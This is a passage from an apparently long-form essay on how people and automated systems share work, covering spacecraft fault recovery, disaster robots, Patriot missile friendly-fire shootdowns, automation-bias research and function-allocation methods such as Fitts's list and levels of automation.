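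The engineers still deserve credit for the idea. They knew that another customer's instrument could do the job and whom to ask for it, while the lander's software could use only the sensors its programmers had connected to it. But the engineers lacked time to test their work, whereas the Voyager team had five months. Deep Space 1's managers could turn down an untested correction because their spacecraft was in no danger.

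### When the fault handling is at fault

Spacecraft also carry automatic fault responses that engineers write before launch. These can fail, as they did on NASA's Lunar Trailblazer, a $72 million probe meant to map water on the Moon (NPR, 2026). It launched on 26 February 2025 and lost contact the next day.

NASA's *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (2025) attributes the probe's failure to a combination of faults. Engineers had set the alarm for excess voltage too low, so the software responded four times to a danger that did not exist, and the responses disrupted other systems. A sign error in another instruction turned the solar panels away from the sun. The board judged that the probe could have survived any one of these problems "given enough time", but it ran out of power.

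This is a clear case of brittleness. Each response depended on an assumption about the spacecraft, and the responses made things worse when the assumptions were wrong. But people had made those assumptions and missed chances to correct them. A power specialist had worked out the right voltage limit, but it never reached the software. The builder, Lockheed Martin, never ran a full test of the panels with the final software, although it was on a list of mandatory tests. A person on the ground is valuable partly because they can correct mistakes that other people made earlier.

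### Why collapsed buildings defeat preset plans

The designers of a spacecraft know every part of it, and space is mostly empty. But a robot in a collapsed building cannot rely on the floor plan. A gap that looks passable may end in a drop, and an aftershock or the rescuers' digging can close it behind the robot. Dust obscures the cameras' view, and concrete and steel block radio signals. No two buildings collapse in the same way, so a route that worked in one is little help in another.

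The Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR), Murphy's organisation, concluded from the World Trade Center and later disasters that responders prefer to control robots remotely for almost every task. CRASAR's *The Legacy of 9/11 for Disaster Robotics* gives three reasons: time is short, "disasters always have a surprise", and responders want to see what the robot sees in real time.

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, give two more reasons why people still steered most of these robots. Some decisions, such as whether a victim is alive, need human judgment based on very little information. The industries involved are also cautious about autonomy. After the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident in 2011, some of the robots could operate autonomously, but the people in charge did not trust them to and had workers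 drive them by remote control. The drivers were plant employees with only brief training, who worked for many hours in protective suits while radiation alarms went off.

Robots at Fukushima Daiichi failed even under remote control. In October 2011, operators had to abandon a robot called Quince in one of the reactor buildings after its communication cable failed. In 2017, they abandoned another that got stuck on debris inside a reactor's containment vessel. They had sent it in because nobody knew what the inside of the vessel looked like.

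TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, first tried to retrieve a sample of melted fuel in August 2024, but stopped because workers had put the pipes that push the retrieval device forward in the wrong order. In September the device's cameras stopped sending pictures, probably because of the radiation, and workers replaced them. The device brought out 0.7 grams in November, and a second attempt in April 2025 brought out less. The three damaged reactors hold an estimated 880 tonnes, and in July 2025 TEPCO put off full-scale removal until at least 2037. A more autonomous device would not obviously have avoided either the pipe error or the camera failure.

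### Who makes the mistakes

Murphy's finding that human error causes more than half of disaster robots' failures rests on few cases. In *How Robots Are Changing Disaster Response and Recovery*, an interview about her review of 34 disasters, she counts only 13 failures that ended a robot's mission. Her figure of about 51% does not match any whole number of cases out of 13, so she may have counted contributing causes separately. She blames the designers more than the operators.

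In a later study with firmer numbers, Murphy, Manzini and Peres recorded 51 human errors in 34 drone missions after Hurricane Ian in 2022. None directly caused the loss of a drone, but errors kept four missions from being completed and delayed the data from 27. Only three missions had no errors. Most of the flying therefore went well, and the problem was getting useful pictures to the people who needed them.

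These counts are not a fair comparison between people and machines, because people were doing nearly all the work that could go wrong and nobody records the failures they prevent. Even so, a team that adds people to handle unforeseen failures should expect them to cause some as well.

### Two robot contests

DARPA set up its Robotics Challenge in response to Fukushima. In the June 2015 final, robots had an hour to do eight tasks, including driving a car, turning a valve and climbing stairs. DARPA deliberately degraded the radio link. Once a robot was indoors, its operators could always reach it at 9,600 bits a second, but the fast link that carried detailed pictures cut out for up to 30 seconds at a time. At the slow rate, a one-megabyte picture would take 14 minutes to send.

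Of 23 teams, three completed all eight tasks. The winner, from the South Korean institute KAIST, took just under 45 minutes. Many robots fell, and several teams later named operators' mistakes as a leading cause. MIT's team blamed its robot's fall from the car on a step its operators had missed. But operators also rescued robots. When Carnegie Mellon's robot fell in a doorway, its operators got it upright from the control room, and it went on to finish third.

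DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, which ended in September 2021 in a former limestone mine in Kentucky, allowed each team only one supervisor. Nobody else could see the robots' data or send them commands during a run. The teams had an hour to find 40 objects, such as backpacks and dummies representing survivors, and report the position of each to within 5 metres.

Walking, driving and flying robots explored by themselves when they were out of contact. Some dropped small radios to extend the network. The supervisor decided which passages were worth exploring, redirected robots that got stuck, and checked the pictures that software had flagged as possibly showing an object. This check mattered because DARPA limited the number of reports, so reporting a false alarm wasted one. Two teams located 23 objects each, and CERBERUS, an international group led by researchers in Norway, won on a tie-break.

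One person now supervised a whole team of robots that could cope with unfamiliar tunnels and a broken communications link, a large change from 2015 that counts in favour of the stopgap view. However, the robots only had to find objects, not turn valves or free anyone, and the best teams missed 17 of the 40. The supervisor had also become more like an analyst than a driver.

### Judging hurricane damage from drone pictures

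AI has also begun to do some of the analysts' work. After Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024, Murphy's colleagues at Texas A&M University used a model to judge damage to buildings from drone pictures. They had trained it on 21,716 examples labelled by people. It assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes.

Its accuracy is harder to state because the labels are uncertain. When the researchers compared labels based on satellite and drone pictures of the same 15,814 buildings after earlier hurricanes, the labels differed for 29% of the buildings, so a model that perfectly matched one set would have scored only 71% against the other. Drone pictures show more detail, so their labels are probably better, but neither kind of picture can show water damage behind an intact wall.

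People still fly the drones, combine the pictures into a map, align building outlines with it, and decide where to send help. Murphy and colleagues' figures from Hurricane Ian suggest that teams lose the most time handling data, so automating more of these steps could help as much as a better model. A new kind of disaster is a harder problem. The training data for a model built to assess wind-torn roofs includes few houses damaged by mudslides, so someone has to notice that its damage assessments no longer apply.

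### Can AI find the fault?

Software has diagnosed faults since at least 1999, when Livingstone identified the failures that testers simulated for Remote Agent. But the testers had chosen failures that Livingstone's model of the hardware covered. A general-purpose AI model can read code, manuals and error logs that were not prepared for it, so it has at least some chance of diagnosing a fault that no designer anticipated.

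OpenRCA tests whether AI models can find the causes of 335 recorded failures in business software, using the systems' logs and other data. In early 2025 the best model solved only about 11%. Models have become much better at programming since then, so the figure is a poor guide to what they can do at the end of 2026. It also comes from business software, where records are plentiful, and there is far less data for diagnosing a spacecraft that has lost its radio.

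The three spacecraft repairs would have posed different problems for such a model. The Deep Space 1 stall came from a known type of error in available code, so the model would have had a good chance of finding it. On Voyager, someone would first have had to scan the paper archive for the model and perhaps question the retired engineers. On Odysseus, the model might have been most useful for checking the engineers' hurried software, since a person needs much longer than 90 minutes to compare new code with old in a large program.

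None of this requires the AI to be on the spacecraft. If it works on the ground beside the engineers, the mission may need fewer specialists, but someone still has to decide whether to send an uncertain correction to a machine that nobody can retrieve. An AI could estimate the risk, but Deep Space 1's managers also had to weigh that risk against a planned asteroid encounter that July.

### Does novelty run out?

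Engineers learn from each failure, so surprises should become rarer. How quickly depends on how rare each possible fault is. Suppose a machine has *N* possible faults, each with a probability *p* of appearing on any one mission, and that each is a surprise only the first time. The expected number of surprises on mission *k* is

*N* × *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*k* − 1).

If a system has 200 possible faults, each with a 1% chance of occurring on any mission, the first mission will have an average of two surprises, and the average will fall to one by about the 70th. With 2,000 faults that each have a 0.1% chance, the first mission will also average two surprises, but halving that average will take about 700 missions. A delivery company might fly 700 times in a day, but a company that lands on the Moon once a year can expect about as many surprises on its tenth attempt as on its first.

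The formula assumes that the machine and its surroundings stay the same, but they usually change because success encourages people to attempt something harder. Perseverance had been on Mars for more than three years when it reached the featureless ground that its software could not handle. Each change of route, software or equipment can introduce new faults.

Intuitive Machines' next lander, Athena, shows both effects. According to Aerospace America, the company added checks so that nobody would leave the rangefinder switched off again, and allowed three orbits before landing instead of one. In March 2025 the rangefinder turned on but gave meaningless readings, and controllers tried for all three orbits to correct it without success. They could have waited up to 11 more days, but the Moon's rotation would have carried the landing site outside the lander's maps. Athena hit the ground at 10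 to 13 metres a second while its software estimated its altitude at about 400 metres.

Athena also had a harder landing site, closer to the Moon's south pole than Odysseus's. Spaceflight Now's *Intuitive Machines’ CEO points to issues that prevented upright touchdown* (2025) reports that the company also blamed long shadows, dim light and the way the lander's software recognised craters. The company had learned to avoid one unexpected problem, but a new fault and the harder site caused others. Such problems were not inevitable, since Firefly's Blue Ghost lander completed its whole mission that same month.

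For its third lander, Intuitive Machines planned 12 orbits before landing, a larger library of crater maps, and backup rangefinders from a second supplier. If one supplier's rangefinder fails as Athena's did, the lander can use the other without help from controllers. The extra orbits give controllers more time to deal with a fault nobody foresaw.

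## Can people do the job that automation leaves them?

An operator who has watched a machine work properly for hours may have to notice a fault and take over within seconds, whereas the engineers who repaired Voyager 1 had five months. If people cannot do this, it weakens both views that give them a lasting role. A partner who misses the machine's mistakes adds little to the work, and it is unfair to hold someone responsible for a decision they had no real chance to judge.

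### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as they can and leave people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, which tend to be rare and difficult. But the easy tasks had kept operators in practice and aware of what the plant was doing. Operators who no longer do those tasks become worse at handling the difficult ones.

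Suppose an operator deals with 1,000 disturbances a year, ten of them hard. Automation that handles the 990 easy ones leaves the operator with 1% of the practice. If a better version leaves only one hard case a year, the operator will have had almost no practice when that case comes. Bainbridge therefore concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

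Operators of automated plants lose both manual skill and knowledge of how the plant works. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while someone out of practice overshoots, has to correct, and cannot easily tell whether the plant is malfunctioning or they have misjudged the controls. Knowledge of the plant fades because people remember best what they use often. The first people to monitor automated plants had once run them by hand, but Bainbridge warned that later generations would lack those skills.

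Operators also lose track of what is happening. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to respond to an alarm at once has no time to do this. Researchers call this loss of awareness and skill the out-of-the-loop problem.

Asking operators to watch more carefully does not help much. In vigilance experiments, even highly motivated people could not effectively monitor a display where very little happened for more than about half an hour. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Requiring operators to write down the readings does not ensure that they pay attention, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. And if a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people, an operator's own judgment is not a reliable way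 to check a particular decision.

These arguments are about how operators perform and do not show that automation makes a plant more dangerous. Suppose a plant has 100 emergencies a year and its operators prevent an accident in 90 of them, leaving ten accidents. If automation cuts the emergencies to ten and the operators now fail in half of them, there are only five accidents, so the plant is safer even though its operators perform much worse. Even if they failed every time, there would be no more accidents than before, though they might be more serious.

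### Taking over after a failure

In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the out-of-the-loop problem with a navigation task. People worked with a program that made none, some or all of the decisions. Then the program failed and they had to decide alone. The more of the deciding it had done, the longer they tended to take and the less they understood of the situation. On a scale where −1 means every increase in automation made recovery worse, the result was −0.84. People's workload did not vary with the amount of automation, so overload is an unlikely explanation. Endsley and Kiris blamed the change from actively making decisions to passively watching the program make them.

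In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments of this kind, including that one. More automation usually meant better performance while the automation worked, with an average correlation of 0.51 on the same scale. But it tended to mean worse performance once people had to take over (−0.34) and less awareness of the situation (−0.29). Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees have farther to fall.

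Only nine of the 18 experiments measured how people performed after a failure, and some of those nine found no loss. The correlations measure how consistently performance fell as automation increased, but not how far it fell, so a drop from 99% to 98% could count as much as one from 90% to 40%.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubt that the effect appears in complex work. For *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they had expert operators carry out realistic tasks in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator and did not find it. Their doubts had built up over several studies, and their 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling: Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment*, lists simulator experiments going back to 1997. In a reply to a critic, they argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so extrapolating from simple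 tasks cannot predict how people will perform in complex systems.

Wickens and colleagues reply that features of the nuclear simulation, its measures and its results weaken the conclusion. Expert crews are also scarce, so studies of them tend to be small and can fail to detect a real effect. But Jamieson and Skraaning's operators resembled the people who run real systems much more closely than most laboratory volunteers do. A real control room has alarms, written procedures and colleagues, any of which might make up for one person's lapse.

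Tao (2021) found part of the trade-off in another nuclear experiment. Highly automated emergency procedures gave good performance and a lower workload but left operators less aware of the situation. This would do no harm as long as the procedure suited the emergency. On this evidence, the out-of-the-loop problem is real, but how much damage it does seems to depend heavily on the setting.

### Checking a machine's answers

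Many operators only accept or reject a machine's recommendations and never take over the controls. The main danger in this role is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, although people can also reject good advice.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

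The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance by 0.54. In one set of experiments, people classified birds and tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was right 73% of the time. Its help raised their accuracy from 81% to 90% on the birds and from 55% to 69% on the reviews, where the AI would have done better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

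Human-computer chess followed this pattern, which is good evidence for the stopgap view. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, and AI has improved so much since then that it would now win more of the comparisons.

However, in more than 95% of the combinations, the AI gave its answer and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned different parts of the task to each in advance. In those, the person and the AI together did slightly better than the stronger of the two alone, but three experiments are too few to tell whether dividing the task helps. The review also left out tasks that neither a person nor an AI could do alone, which matter most to people who think the work needs both. Combining the two led to a small gain, which could be due to chance, on tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image, and to a clear loss on choices between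 fixed options.

The participants also had little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers that reported these experiments. A typical study gave people one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on their answers. Only ten studies told participants the correct answers. When people saw the AI's explanations but not the correct answers, the human–AI combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. When they saw both, it did 0.30 better, though the true figure could plausibly be zero or slightly negative.

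None of the studies compared the same task with and without feedback, so something else about the studies may explain the difference. If feedback does explain it, many field operators are at a disadvantage. A reviewer who vetoes an attack on a truck may never find out whether it was carrying soldiers or vegetables.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. A Patriot's radar tracks objects in the sky, and its computer classifies them by their flight path and other signs. The battery fires only if an operator authorises it in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

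At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend. A nearby Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Tornado's descent matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Programmers had made the criteria very broad to cover the many such missiles around the world. The crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile on their screen, coming straight at them.

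The Patriot battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer, most likely because its equipment had lost power without warning the aircrew. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery did not have it loaded. The Patriot crew fired, as the rules of self-defence allowed, and the missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

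The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who studied the shootdowns for the Army, puts the time at less than 10 seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). The two figures may be measured from different moments. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But if the symbol had been right, waiting could have killed the Patriot crew.

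They also had little information to check the symbol against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at another battery. The British inquiry thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the aircraft as friendly.

Commanders reacted by putting the Patriot launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look, but they left the system in automatic mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how this check failed in early April. Radar interference created a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the system was still in automatic mode, the first launcher to become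 ready fired. Its interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

The director had either forgotten or never known what the machine would do next, a question that Woods says operators keep having to ask when automation gives them little information. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for failing to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unjustified because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The director looks like an example of Elish's moral crumple zone.

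The rest of the Patriots' record helps explain why crews trusted the system. The Defense Science Board (2005) reported that Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and that none of the missiles did any damage. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so the Patriots shot down roughly one friendly flight in 20,000. But because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, even this low error rate meant that two of the 11 engagements, or 18%, killed friendly aircrew.

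### What Hawley found about training

After the war, a general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley traced much of the trouble to decisions the Army had made years earlier. Tests had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the Army did not include this in the crews' training. After the Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army taught crews to react quickly and trust the system without question. It drilled them in fixed routines, gave them little practice in judging confusing cases, and often put inexperienced people in key positions.

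An Army briefing reached a similar conclusion in the summer of 2003. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports the briefing's statement that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft. Bainbridge described a similar loss of skill, but here the Army's choice of what to practise was at least as much a cause as the automation.

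Hawley had argued against relying on automatic mode since 1992, so he was not a neutral judge. But the British inquiry also blamed training that taught crews to trust the system and fire early, and the Defense Science Board called for more operator control. The failures went well beyond automation bias. The inquiry listed eight contributing factors, including the Tornado's faulty equipment and flight routes that ignored where the Patriots were. Even a fully alert crew would have seen the wrong symbol, received no reply, and had almost nobody to ask.

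### AI-assisted targeting in 2026

The Patriot's computer classified objects that might be about to attack it. Militaries now also use AI to find and recommend targets for planned strikes, which can leave a person more time to check the recommendations. But militaries use AI partly for speed. The Pentagon's 2023 AI adoption strategy listed faster kill chains among its goals, and its 2026 strategy calls for redesigning military work around AI.

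Witnesses warned the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a group of members of the US Congress, on 16 September 2026 that a person can be formally responsible for a strike that an AI has largely shaped (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She said AI in Ukraine had cut some decisions from hours to minutes, and she doubted that someone supervising several systems could spot a wrong recommendation in time. She said that in many cases the person lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the machine.

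This testimony comes from a critic. It is plausible given the Patriot and the laboratory experiments, but it does not measure how well military reviewers perform. Official documents show that the Pentagon wants faster decisions and that its rules for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons require human judgment, but they do not show how good that judgment is. Nobody seems to have published how long reviewers spend on each recommendation, how many wrong ones they catch, or how many good ones they reject.

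A military could measure how often reviewers miss errors by slipping recommendations it knows to be wrong into their exercises and counting how many they approve. Bainbridge warned against creating too many artificial failures, because operators will stop trusting the machine. Including only a few among hundreds of ordinary cases would probably avoid this, though collecting enough results would take a long time. Without such figures, a military that requires a human to approve every target knows very little about how many mistakes this prevents.

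### What might help

Practice is the most direct remedy for lost skill. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impossible. At one automated plant, operators switched to manual control on the night shift whenever the managers were away. Simulators can't reproduce unknown faults, so Bainbridge wanted training to teach general ways of solving problems. She thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply intelligence. Hollnagel and Dekker go further and argue that training, procedures and automation work only because people vary what they do.

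The Patriot shows how hard this advice is to follow. The Army added cases like the 2003 shootdowns to its training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. Yet in a 2006 test, conditions like those behind the shootdowns were still common. Hawley had warned beforehand that training for the test was going badly, so it was hardly a fair trial of good training. A decade later, he reported that the Army had not substantially lengthened the training and still moved people on before they became truly proficient. This record suggests that armies neglect practice, and is weaker evidence that practice doesn't work.

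Operators may also stay more alert if they keep part of the work. In the 2014 meta-analysis, losses were most likely once automation went beyond analysing information and began choosing the action. A reviewer might therefore do better with software that marks every vehicle in a picture than with software that selects one to attack. However, using less automation gives up some of the improvement in routine performance that more automation brings.

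Handing the whole task back and forth seems less promising. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance* describes an experiment in which 30 people did a simulated control task, switching between manual and automated periods. Their awareness and performance depended much less on how much of the time the automation ran than on how much of the task it did. The experiment did not test whether regular manual work preserves skills over years, which was the main purpose of Bainbridge's suggestion.

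Better displays could make faults easier to see. An automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so Bainbridge wanted machines to watch for unusual changes and fail obviously. But adding information for the operator may not help. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from showing people the AI's confidence or its reasons. Berger's reanalysis suggests that reasons help when people can also learn how often the AI is right. The Patriot crew might have gained more from a display that gave the Tornado's speed and height and warned that one of the identification codes was missing, although nobody has tested that.

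More time would probably have saved the Tornado. After the second shootdown, the US Air Force stopped the Patriots from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. They did not fire again during the war, but no more ballistic missiles came either, so the restriction was never tested against the threat it was most likely to fail against. Bainbridge thought that faults that develop within seconds required a reliable automatic response, and that designers who could not provide one should not build the system if the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

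Giving reviewers fewer cases also gives them more time for each one. A reviewer with 80 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has six minutes for each. With 960, the reviewer has 30 seconds, hardly enough to open another source of information. Cummings and Mitchell's work on fan-out supports limiting the load. But a reviewer with too few cases risks the boredom seen in vigilance experiments. A lighter load also doesn't always make people more active. In one early study that Bainbridge cites, people left more of the work to the computer when they had little to do, and overrode it much more often when they were busy.

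### Remove the person, change the job or slow the machine

If people check badly, supporters of the stopgap view can fairly ask why anyone should keep them in that role. A reviewer who nearly always agrees may give others a false sense of safety. Gerras and Hill's argument against human review is strongest on this point, and it is supported by experiments in which people worsened the results of an AI that outperformed them.

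But removing an operator who catches few errors does not fix the machine that makes them. If the Patriot van had been empty and the system in automatic mode, it would still have fired at the Tornado. Removing the operator makes sense when the machine alone has shown an acceptable error rate in the conditions where it will be used. The Patriot had not, since its designers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are no returning aircraft to confuse with them.

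Changing the job is a better answer when a person could know something that the machine does not. For example, a Patriot crew in contact with headquarters might have learned that a Tornado was due to return. People who think the work needs both humans and machines have to show that such a role improves results in practice, and the Patriot's later tests are not encouraging.

Slowing the machine makes sense when a mistake is irreversible and a delay does little harm. When a ballistic missile is on its way, a delay can also kill people. One compromise would let the Patriot fire automatically at ballistic missiles but make it wait for approval before firing at anything else. This could have saved the Tornado, but not the F/A-18, because the system misidentified that jet as a ballistic missile.

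The human decision could also move up to commanders, as Hepworth and colleagues propose. Nobody could think carefully about the Tornado in a minute, let alone 10 seconds. But commanders could have spent weeks considering whether to run the Patriots largely on automatic in a sky full of friendly aircraft. To decide well, they would have needed to know how often the computer mistook an aircraft for a missile, and the Army had not made sure that the people using the system knew this could happen.

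## How tasks are divided between people and machines

The Patriot crews' job was hard partly because of how the system's designers divided the work. The computer classified what the radar detected, and the crew had very little time to disagree. Engineers use the term function allocation for deciding which parts of a job people do, which parts machines do and which parts they share. They have devised methods for it since 1951, ranging from a one-page list to computer simulations. The methods lead to different divisions of work, partly because they are based on different reasons for keeping people in the system.

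### Who does it better?

A committee of the US National Research Council drew up Fitts's list of human and machine strengths while preparing for a national air traffic control system. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, presents the list as a comparison of eight attributes. Machines are faster, more powerful, more consistent and better at handling several streams of information at once. People are better at coping with variation and correcting errors. For memory, machines are better at exact reproduction and people are better at principles and strategies.

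To use the list, a designer breaks a job into subtasks, asks which attribute each one depends on, and assigns it to a person or a machine, whichever is better at it. For example, a machine would hold a drone at a constant height for ten hours, because that takes consistency, while a person would work out why the drone is sinking although its readings look normal, which takes inductive reasoning.

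The method is quick, but its answers go out of date. On the list, machines are poor at recognising patterns, but Ukraine's drones can now recognise types of military equipment in camera images. The method therefore treats people as a stopgap, since each such advance moves a task to the machine's list and could eventually leave the person's list empty.

Critics also object that the method repeats the substitution myth by treating people and machines as interchangeable parts. Neither the machine's list nor the person's includes the work of coordinating the two.

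### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote control of underwater vehicles, including their mechanical arms and sensors. They ranked the ways a person and a computer can share a decision on a scale of ten levels. Cummings gives a later version of the scale, which runs roughly as follows:

| Level | What the computer does |
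|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and decides whether to tell the person |
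| 10 | Decides and acts without involving the person |

A person is in the loop for an action up to level 5, on the loop at level 6, and out of the loop from level 7 upwards.

For each decision, such as whether an underwater vehicle should cut a cable, the designer weighs the risk of a mistake against the time available and picks a level of automation. The scale's main advantage over Fitts's list is that it includes intermediate levels. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) points out that designers had traditionally given each task either to a person or to a machine. Intermediate levels offered a way to keep operators involved and so reduce the out-of-the-loop problem.

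A single level of automation cannot describe a system that does several things at once, so in 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. The designer picks a level for each function and considers how the choice will affect the operator's workload, awareness and skill. The designer then checks how reliable the automation is and how serious its errors would be.

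The Patriot shows why the profile is more informative than a single level. Switching the battery from semi-automatic to automatic mode raised the firing decision only from level 5 to level 6. In both modes the computer classified objects largely by itself, and a wrong classification led the crew to fire at the Tornado. Describing the semi-automatic mode simply as "level 5" would have greatly overstated the crew's control.

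Two machines with the same profile can still be very different to work with. One might show its operator why it classified an aircraft as a missile, while the other shows only a symbol. The four levels describe how much the person and the machine each do, but they omit most of the information the two need to exchange.

### Why the Defense Science Board rejected levels

In its 2012 report, the Defense Science Board urged the Pentagon to stop using levels of autonomy. Its panel found that the armed services, and even groups within one service, had spent significant time and money on competing definitions of the levels. Many of them had turned the levels into a roadmap, in which a vehicle would move from one level to the next as its technology improved.

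The Board objected that a vehicle performs many functions at once, and that the best way to divide each one between people and machines changes during a mission. A drone can follow its waypoints by itself while a person decides whether the truck it is filming is hostile, so it operates at two levels of autonomy at the same time. The roadmaps also led programmers to focus on the machine rather than the displays that would show operators what it was doing. The Board said this produced brittle designs that needed extra staff when something unexpected happened.

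Much of this criticism concerns how people used the scale. The Board itself wrote that Sheridan had meant the levels as a vocabulary for describing who does what at a given moment. Cummings defends them on similar grounds, as an imperfect language that helped engineers compare designs. The levels still work well for a single decision, since an operator learns much more from "Level 6 with a ten-second veto" than from "human on the loop."

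The Board proposed a framework to replace the levels. In it, the designer lists the mental work in a mission and sorts it by phase (start, middle or end) and by echelon (vehicle operator, team leader or mission commander). For each combination of phase and echelon, the designer states what the computer does, what the person does and what they share. Software might plan a route before take-off, and the team leader might change it when a new target appears.

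The designer then checks the plan against five trade-offs. One is between performing best in expected conditions and coping with surprises. Another is between following a plan efficiently and noticing when it no longer fits. The other three are between central and local control, the overall picture and local detail, and long-term and short-term goals.

Laying out the work this way shows where nobody has considered automation. The Board found that most autonomy went into controlling individual vehicles. At higher echelons, commanders' staffs often matched dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets largely by hand, although planning software suits such problems well. The framework's weakness is that it has no criteria for choosing between people and computers, so a designer could write "computer" for every phase and echelon without breaking any of its rules.

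### Skill, rule, knowledge and expertise

Cummings's method for dividing tasks between people and machines starts from three kinds of behaviour described by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen. Skill-based behaviour is practised and almost automatic, such as keeping an aircraft level. Rule-based behaviour means following a procedure, such as the checklist for an engine warning light. Knowledge-based behaviour means forming a plan from an understanding of the situation, as the captain of US Airways Flight 1549 did in 2009 when he chose to land in the Hudson River.

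Cummings adds expertise to these. People gain it by using their knowledge in many different and uncertain conditions. By this definition, a pilot who has handled many system failures is more expert than one who has flown for just as long without any.

The designer classifies each subtask as skill-based, rule-based, knowledge-based or expert, and assesses how uncertain its surroundings and sensor readings are. Skill-based tasks go to the machine if it has reliable sensors, and rule-based tasks may go to it if the rules are well established and tested. For knowledge-based tasks, the machine organises and filters data for a person. Expert tasks stay with the person, and the machine assists.

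Considering the uncertainty in a task is more useful for dividing work than only listing the strengths of people and machines. Driverless mining trucks follow a known route so consistently that they wear ruts that hinder other vehicles, unless someone programs some variation into them. In 2014, obeying a traffic officer's gestures was extremely difficult for a driverless car because computer vision was unreliable, even though the task also looks simple.

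The scheme's account of what machines can do is out of date. Cummings wrote that knowledge-based reasoning was beyond computers "for now", and cited a program that recognised cats with 15.8% accuracy as a recent breakthrough. Since then, an AI model has planned a Mars rover's route. Her best evidence for teamwork dates from the same period. In one experiment, a person who coached a highly automated team of search robots improved its results by up to 50%, but a better automated planner would leave less room for improvement. The question about uncertainty is less dated, because even a very capable AI has to guess when its camera has fogged over.

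### Changing the division during a mission

Designers mostly use the methods described so far to divide the work in advance. With adjustable autonomy, the division can change while the machine is running. Only the operator can switch between manual and automatic control in a human-initiative system, while in a mixed-initiative system the software can switch too.

Chiou and colleagues built a mixed-initiative system for a wheeled robot. Its software compared the robot's progress towards its goal with that of an ideal planner. If the robot fell too far behind, the software took control from the operator, or returned control to the operator if the software was already driving.

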